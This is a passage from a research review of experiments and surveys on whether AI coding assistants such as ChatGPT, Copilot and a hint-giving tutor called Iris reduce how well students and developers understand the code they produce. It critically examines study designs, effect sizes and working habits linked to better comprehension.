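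Students in both groups said the functions were getting harder, but ChatGPT users reported a smaller rise in effort. Both groups' ratings started at about 2.9 on a nine-point scale. By the third function, ChatGPT users rated their effort at 4.0 and the others at 5.2. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in pupil size or heart rate, though they had to discard about two-thirds of the heart data.

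*AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) summarises the result as AI-assisted students having "retained far less knowledge". The ChatGPT group had learned less to begin with, rather than forgetting faster, as this wording could suggest. It was already 12 points behind when the session ended, and both groups lost only a point or two over the next two days.

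The second quiz, taken two days later, is also a weaker test of memory than it appears, because it repeated the first. Answering a question from memory helps people remember the answer, so the first quiz probably worked as revision. Students also knew that a follow-up was coming. If half of them had taken only the later quiz, the researchers could have measured how much students remember of code they haven't already been quizzed on.

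### What remembering a line shows

The first question asked students to write down a line of code from their own submission.

| | ChatGPT | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate line, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| No line at all, straight afterwards | 24% | 4% |
| Accurate line, 48 hours later | 45% | 65% |
| No line at all, 48 hours later | 41% | 4% |

As with other recall questions, a correct answer is weak evidence of understanding. Someone who typed `podium` might remember `places = []` and still believe that line 2 does nothing. Typing alone may explain much of the difference, since 15 of the 29 ChatGPT users pasted in the task and accepted the solution it returned.

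Being unable to recall any line is more informative. Someone who had just worked out how a short function works could probably reproduce part of it a few minutes later. The seven ChatGPT users who remembered nothing had therefore probably not read their code closely, although they might have understood it if someone had shown it to them.

The gap between the groups remains without this question. The question was worth 2 of the 20 points, and the counts imply that ChatGPT users averaged about 1.2 on it and the others about 1.8. On the other nine questions, the averages would be roughly 39% for ChatGPT users and 49% for the others. But Bergh and colleagues do not separate the questions about concepts from those about the student's own program, so the gap could mostly reflect a difference in knowledge of programming or in memory of three small functions. The students also took no test beforehand,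 so some of the gap could have existed before they started.

### Whose code it was

ChatGPT users considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for students without AI. On a five-point scale of how strongly they felt the code was theirs, ChatGPT users averaged 2.9 and the others 4.3. Half of the students without AI said they would credit themselves as the sole developer if they published the code. Only 2 of the 29 ChatGPT users said the same, and 11 said they would name ChatGPT as an equal or the main developer.

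Bergh and colleagues interpret this as a further sign that ChatGPT users were less engaged, but it may simply be an accurate account of who wrote the code. The percentages in the ChatGPT group varied widely (a standard deviation of 39 points), as expected when about half the group pasted in a solution and the other half wrote code themselves. Ownership is also a poor measure of understanding, because people can understand a textbook program thoroughly without feeling that it is theirs. It would be more useful to test whether students in the ChatGPT group who claimed more of the code also remembered more of it.

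### Testing people a week later

In three other experiments, participants programmed again without the AI up to a week later, which is closer to the purpose of a course than answering questions about old code.

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023) reports the earliest of these trials, with 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never programmed in a text-based language. Over seven training sessions, about half could use Codex, an early code generator from OpenAI. The Codex users scored 80% on the writing tasks, against 44% for the others. On new tasks without Codex, the two groups did about equally well a day later, and the Codex group did slightly better a week later. However, after each writing task in training, everyone had to modify a working program by hand, and that practice may have kept the Codex users from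 learning less than the others.

In *Fast and Fleeting*, Mahmoud, Asare and colleagues (2025) taught 21 students to break a problem down into classes, the building blocks of an object-oriented program. Students practised with either ChatGPT or a web search, and those using ChatGPT did better on the practice tasks. Within a week, 19 of the students returned to design a new system unaided, and those who had practised with ChatGPT did worse.

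In *Fast and Forgettable* (Gardella, Prather and colleagues, 2026), 22 students programmed for 20 minutes with Copilot and for 20 minutes with another student. They scored 14 points higher with Copilot, on a 100-point scale. About a week later, they repeated all the tasks alone.

| | Delay | Test without AI | After using AI | Comparison group or condition | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
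| Bergh and colleagues | 48 hours | Same recall quiz | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 1 week | New writing tasks | 59% | 50% | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Up to 1 week | New design task | 33% (median) | 52% (median) | No |
| Gardella and colleagues | About 1 week | Same tasks again | 67 points | 72 points | No |

Gardella and colleagues also report that scores fell 19 points more after working with Copilot than after working with a partner (p = 0.054 after correction). This mostly reflects the loss of Copilot's help. If an assistant raises someone's first score, their score can drop more without it, even if they remember as much as everyone else.

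Only one of the four delayed tests, the UNSW quiz, showed a significant difference, and it was the only one that didn't require programming. The others had too few students to rule out a serious loss. In the Copilot experiment, for example, the effect on retest scores could plausibly be anywhere from a 17-point loss to a 7-point gain. We still don't know whether students who practise with AI are worse programmers a week later.

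### A tutor that withholds the solution

One of the UNSW students the researchers dropped had asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only questions and hints. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second function. In Munich, a third of the students had a tutor the university had built for this purpose.

Bassner, Lenk-Ostendorf and colleagues published the Munich trial in 2026 as *Less stress, better scores, same learning*, and the website of the tutor, Iris, gives the trial's figures under *Study Results*. Students in an introductory course worked on a 90-minute exercise in adding up numbers with several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. For instance, four threads might each add up a quarter of a list, and the program must wait for all four to finish before it combines their totals. This is hard for beginners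 because a program that doesn't wait may still give the right answer on some runs.

Eighty-eight students could use ChatGPT, 91 could use the tutor, called Iris, and 96 had only ordinary web resources. According to TUM's *An AI-driven virtual tutor for computer science education*, Iris can access the student's code and test results. It can respond with a pointer to the lines that matter, a guiding question, a general strategy or a similar example. It checks that a reply doesn't reveal the solution before sending it.

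| Average | ChatGPT | Iris | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise score | 71.8% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Frustration rating | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Intrinsic motivation rating | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Both AI groups did far better on the exercise than the group without AI (Cohen's d = 1.10 for ChatGPT and 0.76 for Iris). All three groups improved on a knowledge test taken before and after the exercise, and the differences between them were not significant (p = 0.31). The differences in code comprehension were not significant either (p = 0.14). Judging by these tests, students who got less than a third of the exercise right learned about as much as those who got nearly three-quarters right.

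This trial's finding of no difference is more convincing than Oregon State's because the trial was larger. With about 90 students in each group, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. It could have missed a small loss, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as the UNSW estimate of 0.71. A more serious concern is that quality filters cut the sample from 452 students to 275. If the tools affected who met the criteria, the remaining groups may not be comparable. Some of the improvement in all three groups may also come from taking a similar test twice.

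Both AI groups reported less frustration and lower cognitive load, meaning that the task demanded less mental effort. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) adds that only the tutor, Iris, increased motivation. Motivation was significantly higher with Iris than without AI (d = 0.55), while the increase with ChatGPT fell just short of significance (d = 0.32, p = 0.076). But the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.23), so the trial doesn't show that hints motivate students more than full solutions do.

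Students found ChatGPT easier to use than Iris and better at resolving their problems, and those who used it did not learn significantly less than the other students. The researchers call ChatGPT's appeal a "comfort trap", and TUM writes that the feeling of smooth progress hides "less learning", but the test results don't support this.

### Why withholding answers changed so little

Iris users scored almost twice as high on the exercise as students without AI, but showed no significant gain in understanding. This result doesn't fit the way people often explain the comprehension-performance gap, which is that students don't have to think because the AI supplies the answer. If that were right, Iris users should have learned more than ChatGPT users.

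Hints could plausibly have this effect. Suppose a student's program combines the four totals before the threads have finished. Iris gives a hint that points to the line and includes a question about what the other threads are doing at that moment. The student looks up the command that waits for a thread, adds it, and the tests pass. The student wrote all the code but did not find the fault, and finding it was the part of the exercise that required understanding threads.

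Alternatively, there may have been no harm for the tutor to prevent, because ChatGPT users may have learned as much as students without AI. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students did worse on their own after unrestricted access to GPT-4, and a version that gave hints removed most of the harm. The Munich result doesn't contradict this, since its ChatGPT users showed no clear harm.

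*AI literacy over tool design* (2026), a longer comparison in a programming course, also found no learning benefit from limiting AI help. Students with a limited number of hints and students with unrestricted AI made similar gains on a test of concepts between weeks 2 and 7, though the students with limited hints became more confident.

Restricting an assistant may also backfire. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave each of 132 beginners one of four assistants, all of which refused to write complete solutions. Nearly everyone passed every test, and the students then had to explain a bug they had fixed. Those whose assistant could see their code but would only ask questions had the smallest share of full explanations, though the differences were not significant. They also rated their assistant lowest for helping them complete the tasks.

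The Munich researchers suggest that Iris had another advantage, which was to let students who understood the material stand out. Iris users' exercise scores spread across the whole range, while ChatGPT users' scores clustered near the top. If the researchers are right, teachers could learn more about students' understanding from scores earned with Iris than from scores earned with ChatGPT. However, the ChatGPT scores had the largest standard deviation of the three groups, at 40 points, so a fair number of them must have been very low. Checking the researchers' suggestion would require the same comparison of correlations as checking the decoupling claim at Oregon State.

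### A loss in Sydney, no gain in Munich

The delay can't explain why the two trials' results conflict, because the UNSW students were already behind on the first quiz and the Munich researchers gave no later test.

The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference in results. The UNSW quiz asked partly about the student's own code, which people remember better if they wrote it themselves, whereas the Munich test was about concepts. In the browser-game experiment, agent users were much worse at recognising their own code but no worse at predicting the effect of a change. Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, asked 27 first-year students about concepts straight after they had programmed in C. Those who had used ChatGPT did about as well as the others on one topic and better on another, although the researchers had not assigned the groups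 at random. But AI users did clearly worse on the Trio library quiz, which was also about concepts.

The difficulty of the task may matter as much. Without AI, the Munich students scored only 30% on the exercise. Many may have been stuck for much of the session, in which case the students who used ChatGPT missed little useful practice. The UNSW students scored 69% without AI, and most developers without AI finished both Trio tasks, so the people who used AI in those experiments gave up practice they could have completed. Several other results fit this explanation. The Rostock participants all got their own code working and then searched it faster than AI-assisted code. The Oregon State students and the young learners struggled without AI, and working without it gave them no clear advantage in understanding or learning.

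This pattern comes from comparing experiments that also differ in many other ways. A proper test would vary the difficulty of the exercise within one trial. If the pattern holds, students lose the most by using AI on exercises they could have done without it.

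## Evidence from working developers and from later maintenance

AI assistants help many professional developers get more done. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Over two to eight months, developers with access to GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week. But Cui and colleagues didn't measure how well anyone understood the code, and their only check on its quality was how often it built successfully.

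Most of the experiments that measured understanding used students. The Trio experiment is an exception, but its quiz covered a library rather than the developers' own programs. Other evidence on working developers comes from a few small experiments, surveys in which developers describe their own understanding, and studies of what happens to code later. The surveys and the studies of code don't test what developers understand, so they can't replace the experiments.

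### More finished work, but more wrong answers

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, ran an experiment much like the one at Oregon State, but included some professionals. They analysed data from 69 people in Italy, Spain and Switzerland: 14 professional developers, 8 researchers and 47 students.

Each participant spent up to 75 minutes on each of two tasks. They could use any AI tools for one task and only ordinary web resources for the other. One task involved writing a new program and the other extending existing code. The professionals, for example, wrote a program to manage a gift list, and added scores, nicknames and a top-ten list to a 113-line Snake game. Unlike at Oregon State, about half of the participants started with AI and the rest without.

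After each task, an OpenAI model generated questions about the participant's code. Most tasks had six questions about which line did a certain job and three that required an explanation of the logic or of a choice the participant had made. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code, but couldn't search the web or use AI. The researchers discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless, and marked the answers without knowing who had used AI.

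| Median | With AI | Without AI | Significant in the first session alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for completed work, out of 100 | 84 | 35 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Time on the task | 43 min | 63 min | No (p = 0.72) |
| Correct answers | 87.5% | 100% | Yes (p = 0.047) |
| Time spent answering | 14 min | 11 min | No (p = 0.44) |

The last column checks for carryover between conditions by looking at the first session, before anyone had worked under the other condition. The 20-minute saving did not hold up in this check, and Martin-Lopez and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from it. The safer finding is that participants completed much more of the task with AI but answered fewer questions correctly. This is the stronger kind of comprehension-performance gap, in which understanding falls.

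The fall was modest. Participants had between four and nine valid questions per task, and a drop from 100% to 87.5% is equivalent to one wrong answer in eight. The statistical model estimates a smaller loss, about 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 11. The true loss could be larger than the quiz could detect, because many people without AI answered every question correctly and could not score higher.

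Participants had their code in front of them, so poor memory for exact lines is a less plausible explanation here than in the browser-game or Rostock experiments. AI users usually had more code to search, which could have made the right line harder to find. But they also did worse on the questions that asked for explanations, and that difference was significant (p = 0.02), while the difference in finding lines was not (p = 0.09).

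Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured "code ownership", by which they mean the ability to answer questions about code one has just written, not the feeling of ownership that the students in Sydney rated.

#### What it shows about the professionals

When Martin-Lopez and colleagues analysed only the 22 professionals and researchers, the gain in completed work remained significant but the loss of understanding did not. The estimated loss was about the same as for the whole sample, but the group was too small to measure it precisely. For a professional who answers 90% of the questions correctly without AI, the estimate implies about 83% with AI. The 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 94%, so professionals might lose a great deal of understanding or none.

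The groups also worked on different tasks, so the experiment can't show whether experience protects people. Undergraduates scored almost the same with AI (82% on average) as without it (85%), possibly because their tasks left few design choices to ask about.

The largest loss of understanding was among master's students who wrote a set of automated tests. Students with AI completed more of the task than those without it (a median of 100 points against 42.5), but answered fewer of the questions correctly (an average of 55% against 93%). Martin-Lopez and colleagues take this as a warning that understanding suffers most on the tasks where AI helps most.

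Only 12 students did this task, though, and each did it either with AI or without it. The averages for all the master's students suggest that the result reversed on their second task, with roughly 68% correct with AI and 60% without (assuming the 12 students split evenly). If so, the students who wrote the tests without AI scored higher on both tasks, and the large difference may be partly because they were stronger students.

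### A new developer's first assignment

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) recreated a situation that junior developers often face, joining a project and having to make a change across several parts of it. The 21 participants were students with an average of 1.4 years of professional experience. They worked on an online shop with 234 files in the frontend, the part users see, and 13 in the backend, which handles data.

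The first task, letting users register, required changes to at least five files in both parts of the application. Eleven participants could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and ten had only ordinary web resources. The second task, letting users log in, required similar changes, but nobody could use AI or the web. After each task, participants sketched how the relevant parts of the system fit together and answered multiple-choice questions about the details.

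Six of the 11 people with ChatGPT finished the registration task, compared with four of the 10 without it. Average comprehension, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. The 95% interval for the difference in comprehension, calculated from the reported averages and spread, runs from about 0.26 worse with ChatGPT to 0.20 better.

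They then sorted the participants into three types, which they call personas. Self-sufficient developers could understand the system, plan a change and carry it out themselves. "Understanding-gated" developers formed their own understanding and plan but tended to need AI to implement the plan. AI-steered developers let the assistant decide what to do next, or struggled to start without it.

| Persona | People | Finished registration | Finished login, without help | Average comprehension |
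|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Understanding-gated | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.76 |
| AI-steered | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.36 |

The AI-steered participants understood about half as much as the others, and none of them could make the similar change without help. Alakmeh and colleagues argue that comparing only the averages with and without AI hides this difference.

However, the low comprehension scores partly reflect how Alakmeh and colleagues defined the personas. They sorted participants using files that already contained the sketches, quiz answers and task results. A high-scoring sketch counted as a sign of being self-sufficient or understanding-gated, and getting lost in the codebase counted as a sign of being AI-steered. Three of the eight AI-steered participants had no AI during the experiment, so using it there can't have caused their low scores. They may have relied on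 AI too much in the past, or they may just have been less skilled. The researchers acknowledge that they can't always tell these two explanations apart.

The login task is also weaker evidence against AI-steered work than it first appears, because none of the ten understanding-gated developers finished it either, although one came close. Evidently, developers needed to know the programming tools well enough to write the code, as well as understand how the parts of the system fit together.

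The registration results are more informative about decoupling. With ChatGPT, four of the five AI-steered participants finished, compared with two of the six others. Without ChatGPT, none of the three AI-steered participants finished, compared with four of the seven others. The AI-steered participants, who understood least, thus finished more often than the others with ChatGPT and less often without it, as one would expect from decoupling. But the groups are tiny, and the way participants worked with ChatGPT helped determine their persona, so these results can only suggest what to look for in a larger experiment.

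### What developers say about their own understanding

Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. All of them used AI for programming, and 93% did so several times a day.

The researchers asked respondents which problems on a list they had experienced because of AI-generated code. Reduced understanding of that code was ticked by 64.2%, the same share ticked declining skills or problem-solving, and 73.7% ticked over-dependence on AI. But when asked whether AI had helped them learn new concepts or technologies, 64.2% answered "significantly" and another 32.1% "somewhat".

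These answers are compatible. A developer might learn how a new database works by asking an assistant, yet be unable to explain the code the assistant wrote for last week's feature. One interviewee had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could check what the project did but not its code.

The interviews also include examples of developers losing track of code. One had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, still hadn't looked at every file. Sixteen of the 20 had struggled to work out why AI-generated code was written the way it was, and seven of them blamed missing comments or documentation. The interviewers had asked for a case in which the interviewee or a colleague didn't know the reason behind such code, so it's not surprising that most could think of one.

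In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, about three-quarters of them software engineers. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what they want and leaves the code to an AI agent. Of the respondents, 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand. All but one had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

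Neither figure shows how often these problems occur. Someone who was confused by a single answer in two years could agree with the first statement, and most experienced programmers have probably also accepted a colleague's code with a subtle bug in it. Without a comparison to human-written code, it's hard to know how much worse AI makes either problem.

#### Incomplete checking

About 73% of Latif and colleagues' respondents checked code by running it and looking at the output. Only 27% used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, and 21% had colleagues review the code. Just a quarter said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away.

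Interviewees and respondents gave several reasons for accepting code they hadn't properly checked. One merged a change after only skimming it because the assistant had confidently listed all the unusual cases it had handled. Another accepted code despite doubts because throwing it away would waste the money spent generating it. A third wrote "It worked, but I didn't understand it" about code whose structure they had been unable to explain in a code review.

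People who said they read more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs (a correlation of −0.53) and were less likely to feel that the code wasn't theirs (−0.46). Careful reading may well have these effects, but the same people supplied both answers, and someone who likes to think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer mistakes. Latif and colleagues therefore treat these correlations as exploratory.

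#### Why the percentages are unreliable

In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 90% of respondents said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. This is hard to compare with the quarter of Latif and colleagues' respondents who read every line, because "verify" could mean anything from running a program once to reading all of it. The wording mattered even within Jahan and colleagues' survey. Only five respondents said they rarely or never verify the code, but 14 ticked "rarely validate" on a later question about production code, where one would expect people to be more careful.

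The Rostock participants were likewise more negative about generated code in general than about the method they had just written with AI. General statements about AI may partly reflect what people have heard or expect.

Neither survey included developers working without AI, so the surveys can't show how well the respondents would otherwise have understood their code. For both, the researchers recruited volunteers through professional networks and social media in one country, and some people may have answered both. These samples can show that many developers have noticed the problem, but not how common it is among developers in general or how much understanding they have lost.

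A list of problems can also obscure the benefits. When Jahan and colleagues asked an open question about how AI had improved software quality, 25 of 118 people mentioned help with understanding code. Borg and colleagues cite a survey of 669 users of IBM's coding assistant, who used it mainly to understand code rather than generate it.

#### Asking developers to explain what they had just built

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small web application using AI tools of their choice, in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Partway through, they asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the application. This is better evidence than the survey because the researchers could see whether the developers were familiar with the code.

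Three developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find it. Two more had typed very little but found it just as quickly, because their team's conventions had made the agent use a structure they already knew.

Latif and colleagues conclude that understanding depended on writing or deliberately reading the code, or on knowing its conventions, and not on seniority. Their list of participants makes this less certain, because all three developers who couldn't find the file were among the study's five juniors. Another junior, an intern, found it immediately, so experience wasn't the only factor. But the researchers did not assign anyone to write more or less of the code by hand, and the developers who chose to write the critical parts may already have been better at finding their way around a program.

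### Giving the code to somebody else

Borg and colleagues tested whether, when one developer adds a feature with AI, the next developer finds that code harder to change. The study had 151 remote participants, about half in each of two phases, and 95% were professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application. Those who were used to AI assistants and preferred working with them used one, and the others worked without. The median completion time was 30.7% lower for AI users, and the researchers estimate that habitual users took 55.9% less time. Because the two groups had different preferences, these figures may partly reflect differences between the developers.

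In the second phase, new participants each received one of the finished solutions at random and had to develop it further without AI. Borg and colleagues measured how long this took and the resulting code's score on CodeHealth, a scale from 1 to 10 on which code loses points for features known to make it hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. They also measured how much of the code the tests covered and how productive participants felt.

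They found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between solutions written with and without AI. A further analysis suggested that any improvement from AI was small at most and very uncertain. So the experiment gives no sign that AI made the code harder to maintain, but it doesn't prove that both kinds of code were equally easy to change.

#### Why this doesn't test the author's understanding

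Borg and colleagues measured how long newcomers took to change the code, not how well its original authors understood it, so their result doesn't contradict the experiments in which AI users understood their code less well. Suppose one developer writes the `podium` function by hand and knows why line 2 copies the list, while another gets the same function from an assistant and doesn't know what the line is for. A newcomer would take just as long to change either version, because the code is identical. The second phase would therefore show no difference, even though only one author understood the function.

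In a team, that difference could matter because the newcomer might ask the author about line 2 before deleting it, or the author might have to fix the function later. In the browser-game experiment, students extended their own programs, so their results depended on both the quality of the code and how well they understood it. In Borg and colleagues' second phase, newcomers worked from the code alone, without help from the developers who wrote it. If those developers had also returned to change their own solutions, the researchers could have measured the developers' advantage over newcomers, and whether it was smaller for those who had used AI.

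The second phase also has limits as a test of the code. The researchers randomly assigned solutions to newcomers, but they didn't randomize which solutions came from AI users. If stronger Java programmers were less inclined to use AI, their skill could hide a benefit of the assistant. The researchers adjusted for Java proficiency and habitual AI use, but they can't have captured every difference. Many participants also took breaks, so the researchers largely replaced the recorded times with participants' own estimates.

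The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents came into wide use. It also followed each solution through only one further change, so problems that build up over dozens of changes would not have had time to appear.

### Projects that adopted an AI code editor

Code repositories store every version of a project's code, so their data can cover those longer periods. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), He, Miller and colleagues studied 806 projects on GitHub, which hosts such repositories, to see what changed when the projects adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

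Borg and colleagues say that He and colleagues used difference-in-differences. Suppose projects that adopt Cursor go from 100 to 150 changes a month, while comparable projects without it go from 100 to 110. The method attributes 40 of the 50 extra changes to Cursor, because the other 10 would probably have happened anyway.

A study by He and colleagues found a large increase in speed, measured by the number of saved changes and lines of code added. Code complexity also rose substantially, as did warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely problems without running it. The gain in speed was short-lived, but the added complexity lasted. They conclude that early productivity gains tend to give way to more maintenance work. Jahan and colleagues cite another study of 2,755 repositories, in which Xu and colleagues associated AI adoption with more rework and more review effort.

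These results are less reassuring than those of Borg and colleagues' experiment, but both could be right. A project that adds features much faster may become harder to manage even if each feature written with AI is as easy to extend as one written by hand. Developers also chose when their projects adopted Cursor. If some adopted it just as they were starting a burst of new work, their speed would have risen and then fallen even without AI. Difference-in-differences can't correct for this unless the comparison projects were starting similar bursts.

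A loss of understanding could be one cause of the growing complexity. Someone who doesn't know that a function already exists may have the assistant write another one. A respondent in Jahan and colleagues' survey described an approval system, first built by AI, in which changing one value meant editing six places. But complexity can also grow because a project gains features, or because developers who understand the code are in a hurry. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to question developers about their code as well as count what they add to it.

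## Habits of use that go with better or worse understanding

In most of these experiments, people who used the same tool on the same task varied widely in how well they understood the result. Several research groups therefore reviewed their screen recordings, logs and prompts to see what the higher scorers had done differently. Because participants chose their own ways of working, these comparisons can show which habits go with understanding, but not whether the habits produce it.

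### What Copilot users stopped doing

Qiao and colleagues (2025) labelled what the 18 participants in the first version of the Oregon State experiment were doing from second to second, such as viewing code, writing a prompt or running a test (*Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*). Without Copilot, participants edited by hand for 91% of the time they spent writing code. With Copilot, hand editing fell to 28%, and they mostly pasted code from the chat (33%) or had Copilot insert it (25%).

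Writing code also took up less of the session, 16% instead of 28%. Together, these figures mean that editing by hand fell from about a quarter of the session to less than 5%, or from almost eight minutes to less than a minute and a half in a full half-hour.

The time participants spent viewing code hardly changed (31% without Copilot and 26% with it, not a significant difference). With Copilot, they almost stopped searching the web and spent that time writing prompts and reading the replies. This may help explain why average quiz scores didn't differ much, since people had the code in front of them for about as long either way. But "viewing code" covers any time spent in the editor or the list of files, so it doesn't distinguish tracing a function from scrolling to the place to paste.

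The most common sequence with Copilot was to write a prompt, read the response and insert the code. Suppose Copilot suggests that a student convert a distance from miles to feet just before the form saves it. The student can paste in the line and pass the tests without finding out which other functions read that number.

Qiao and colleagues wrote that developers take suggestions without internalising the structure of the code, and cited *The Widening Gap* (2024), by Prather and colleagues, as having noted the same thing. That paper is weaker support than the citation suggests. Prather and colleagues watched 21 beginners work on a programming problem with generative AI, tracked their eye movements and interviewed them. All but one solved the problem. Some students used the tools to get code they already had in mind and ignored unhelpful suggestions. Others struggled, but thought they had done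 better than they had. This is good evidence that beginners can misjudge themselves when working with AI. But Prather and colleagues did not test how well the students understood their finished code, and a beginner's exercise has little existing structure to internalise.

### Verification loops

In the latest revision of their paper, Qiao and colleagues split the 15 remaining participants by comprehension score into groups of eight and seven. The higher scorers moved from writing code to viewing it 4.7 times as often as the lower scorers (10.8 against 2.3 on the researchers' measure). The researchers use the term "verification loop" for repeatedly moving between writing or inserting code and inspecting it.

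The lower scorers spent 24.0% of the session on Copilot's replies, compared with 8.2% for the higher scorers. This suggests that reading an assistant's output is not enough to understand the code.

Qiao and colleagues describe two ways of working. In active integration, the programmer inspects, changes and tests the AI's output and connects it to the rest of the system. In passive delegation, the programmer leaves much of the reasoning to the AI and judges the result by whether it looks plausible or passes the tests. The student who pasted the line about feet and passed the tests was delegating. A student who was integrating might paste the same line and pass the same tests, but also open the function that displays saved distances, notice that it expects feet too, and go back to check that the conversion happens only once.

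These are ways of handling a particular suggestion, not types of programmer. Qiao and colleagues point out that the same person may integrate one suggestion and delegate the next, depending on time pressure, difficulty and how good the suggestion looks.

The difference between the groups is striking for such a small experiment. The reported effect size for verification loops is 0.96, apparently on a scale where 1 would mean that every higher scorer used them more than every lower scorer. But there are several reasons not to take the factor of 4.7 at face value.

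The loops may partly measure how much of the work people did themselves, since someone can move from writing to viewing without checking the AI's work. People who type code by hand keep looking at the code around it, and the higher scorers also spent more time writing. Someone who pastes one complete answer can move from writing to viewing only once.

Splitting people at the middle score also makes a gradual relationship look like a difference between two kinds of people. Suppose verification loops and quiz scores had a correlation of 0.5, so that one accounted for a quarter of the variation in the other. The top and bottom halves would differ in how often they used verification loops by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. With 15 people, someone near the middle could also change groups by scoring half a point higher or lower on the quiz. A correlation across all 15 people would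 use each person's actual score.

Ten categories of activity allow 90 possible moves between them. Qiao and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the loops, which would be fairly unlikely to occur by chance even among 90 comparisons. But the strongest of many differences in a small sample usually shrinks when someone repeats the experiment.

### Prompts and reviews in the browser-game experiment

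The students who built a game with a coding agent could hardly loop this way, because the agent did most of the writing. Balepur and colleagues looked instead at how the 27 agent users wrote their prompts and what they did with the agent's edits. They used a Google model to sort all 152 prompts into four strategies, and one of the researchers agreed with its classifications on 94% of a sample of 50.

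| What students did at least once | Students | Average quiz score | Average background score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | |
| Asked for an explanation of the codebase | 6 | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| Copied the task's criteria | 25 | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Reported a problem for the agent to fix | 5 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Turned the criteria into code terms | 9 | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| **Reviews** | | | |
| Sent a new prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
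| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

A student copying the criteria might paste in the sentence that asks for a status line, while a student putting them into code terms would tell the agent to show a particular variable in a paragraph under the heading. Students who put the criteria into code terms scored about nine percentage points higher than those who copied them, although the two groups had similar background scores.

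However, these groups overlap. Of the 27 students, 25 copied criteria at some point, including at least seven of the nine who used code terms. The average for students who copied is therefore close to the average for all agent users, and the comparison is between a third of the students and nearly all of them.

The paper's text also says that students who copied had the lowest comprehension, but in its table the six who asked for explanations scored lower. That doesn't fit well with the idea that asking questions protects understanding. One possible reason for their low score is that some of these requests were about the project as a whole, and a student who asks before the agent has written much gets an explanation of the starter files.

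Balepur and colleagues also regressed comprehension on the share of each student's prompts that used each strategy, holding background score constant. Every other strategy was associated with lower comprehension than using code terms. But the estimates imply that a student with an average background who used only code terms would score about 110% on the quiz. Code terms made up only about 9% of prompts, so this figure extrapolates well beyond what students did, and the regression supports the direction of the difference but not its size.

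Alternatively, the student may have read the code before writing the prompt, since a student has to know that a variable exists to tell the agent which heading to show it under. The quiz would then have measured what the student already knew.

The results for reviewing edits are more like those for verification loops. Students who accepted each file separately scored 16 points higher than those who let edits through by sending the next prompt. Based on the estimate in the researchers' regression, their stronger backgrounds account for almost 6 of those points. Their average was still below that of the chatbot users, who had written most of their code themselves.

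Only seven students clicked "accept" on each file, and doing so does not prove that they read it. Students who rejected edits or changed them by hand scored no better than those who accepted everything at once. Changing the AI's code is part of active integration, so one would expect these students to understand more. Perhaps they stepped in mainly when the agent had made a mistake, in which case their code was also harder to follow.

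Among the chatbot users, those who asked for a small piece of code or help with the design scored 83 to 85%. Those who tried to get the chatbot to debug their code or break its rules scored 76 to 78%. The groups' background scores differed in the same direction, by up to 17 points, so weaker programmers may have needed the kind of help the chatbot refused to give. Balepur and colleagues describe all of these analyses as exploratory.

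### Asking for code and asking about it

Oertel and colleagues checked whether similar habits mattered when the Rostock participants searched their AI-assisted code for planted errors. They used the share of lines in the finished method that came from the assistant as a sign of reliance, and how much of the task description participants had copied into their prompts as a sign of low engagement.

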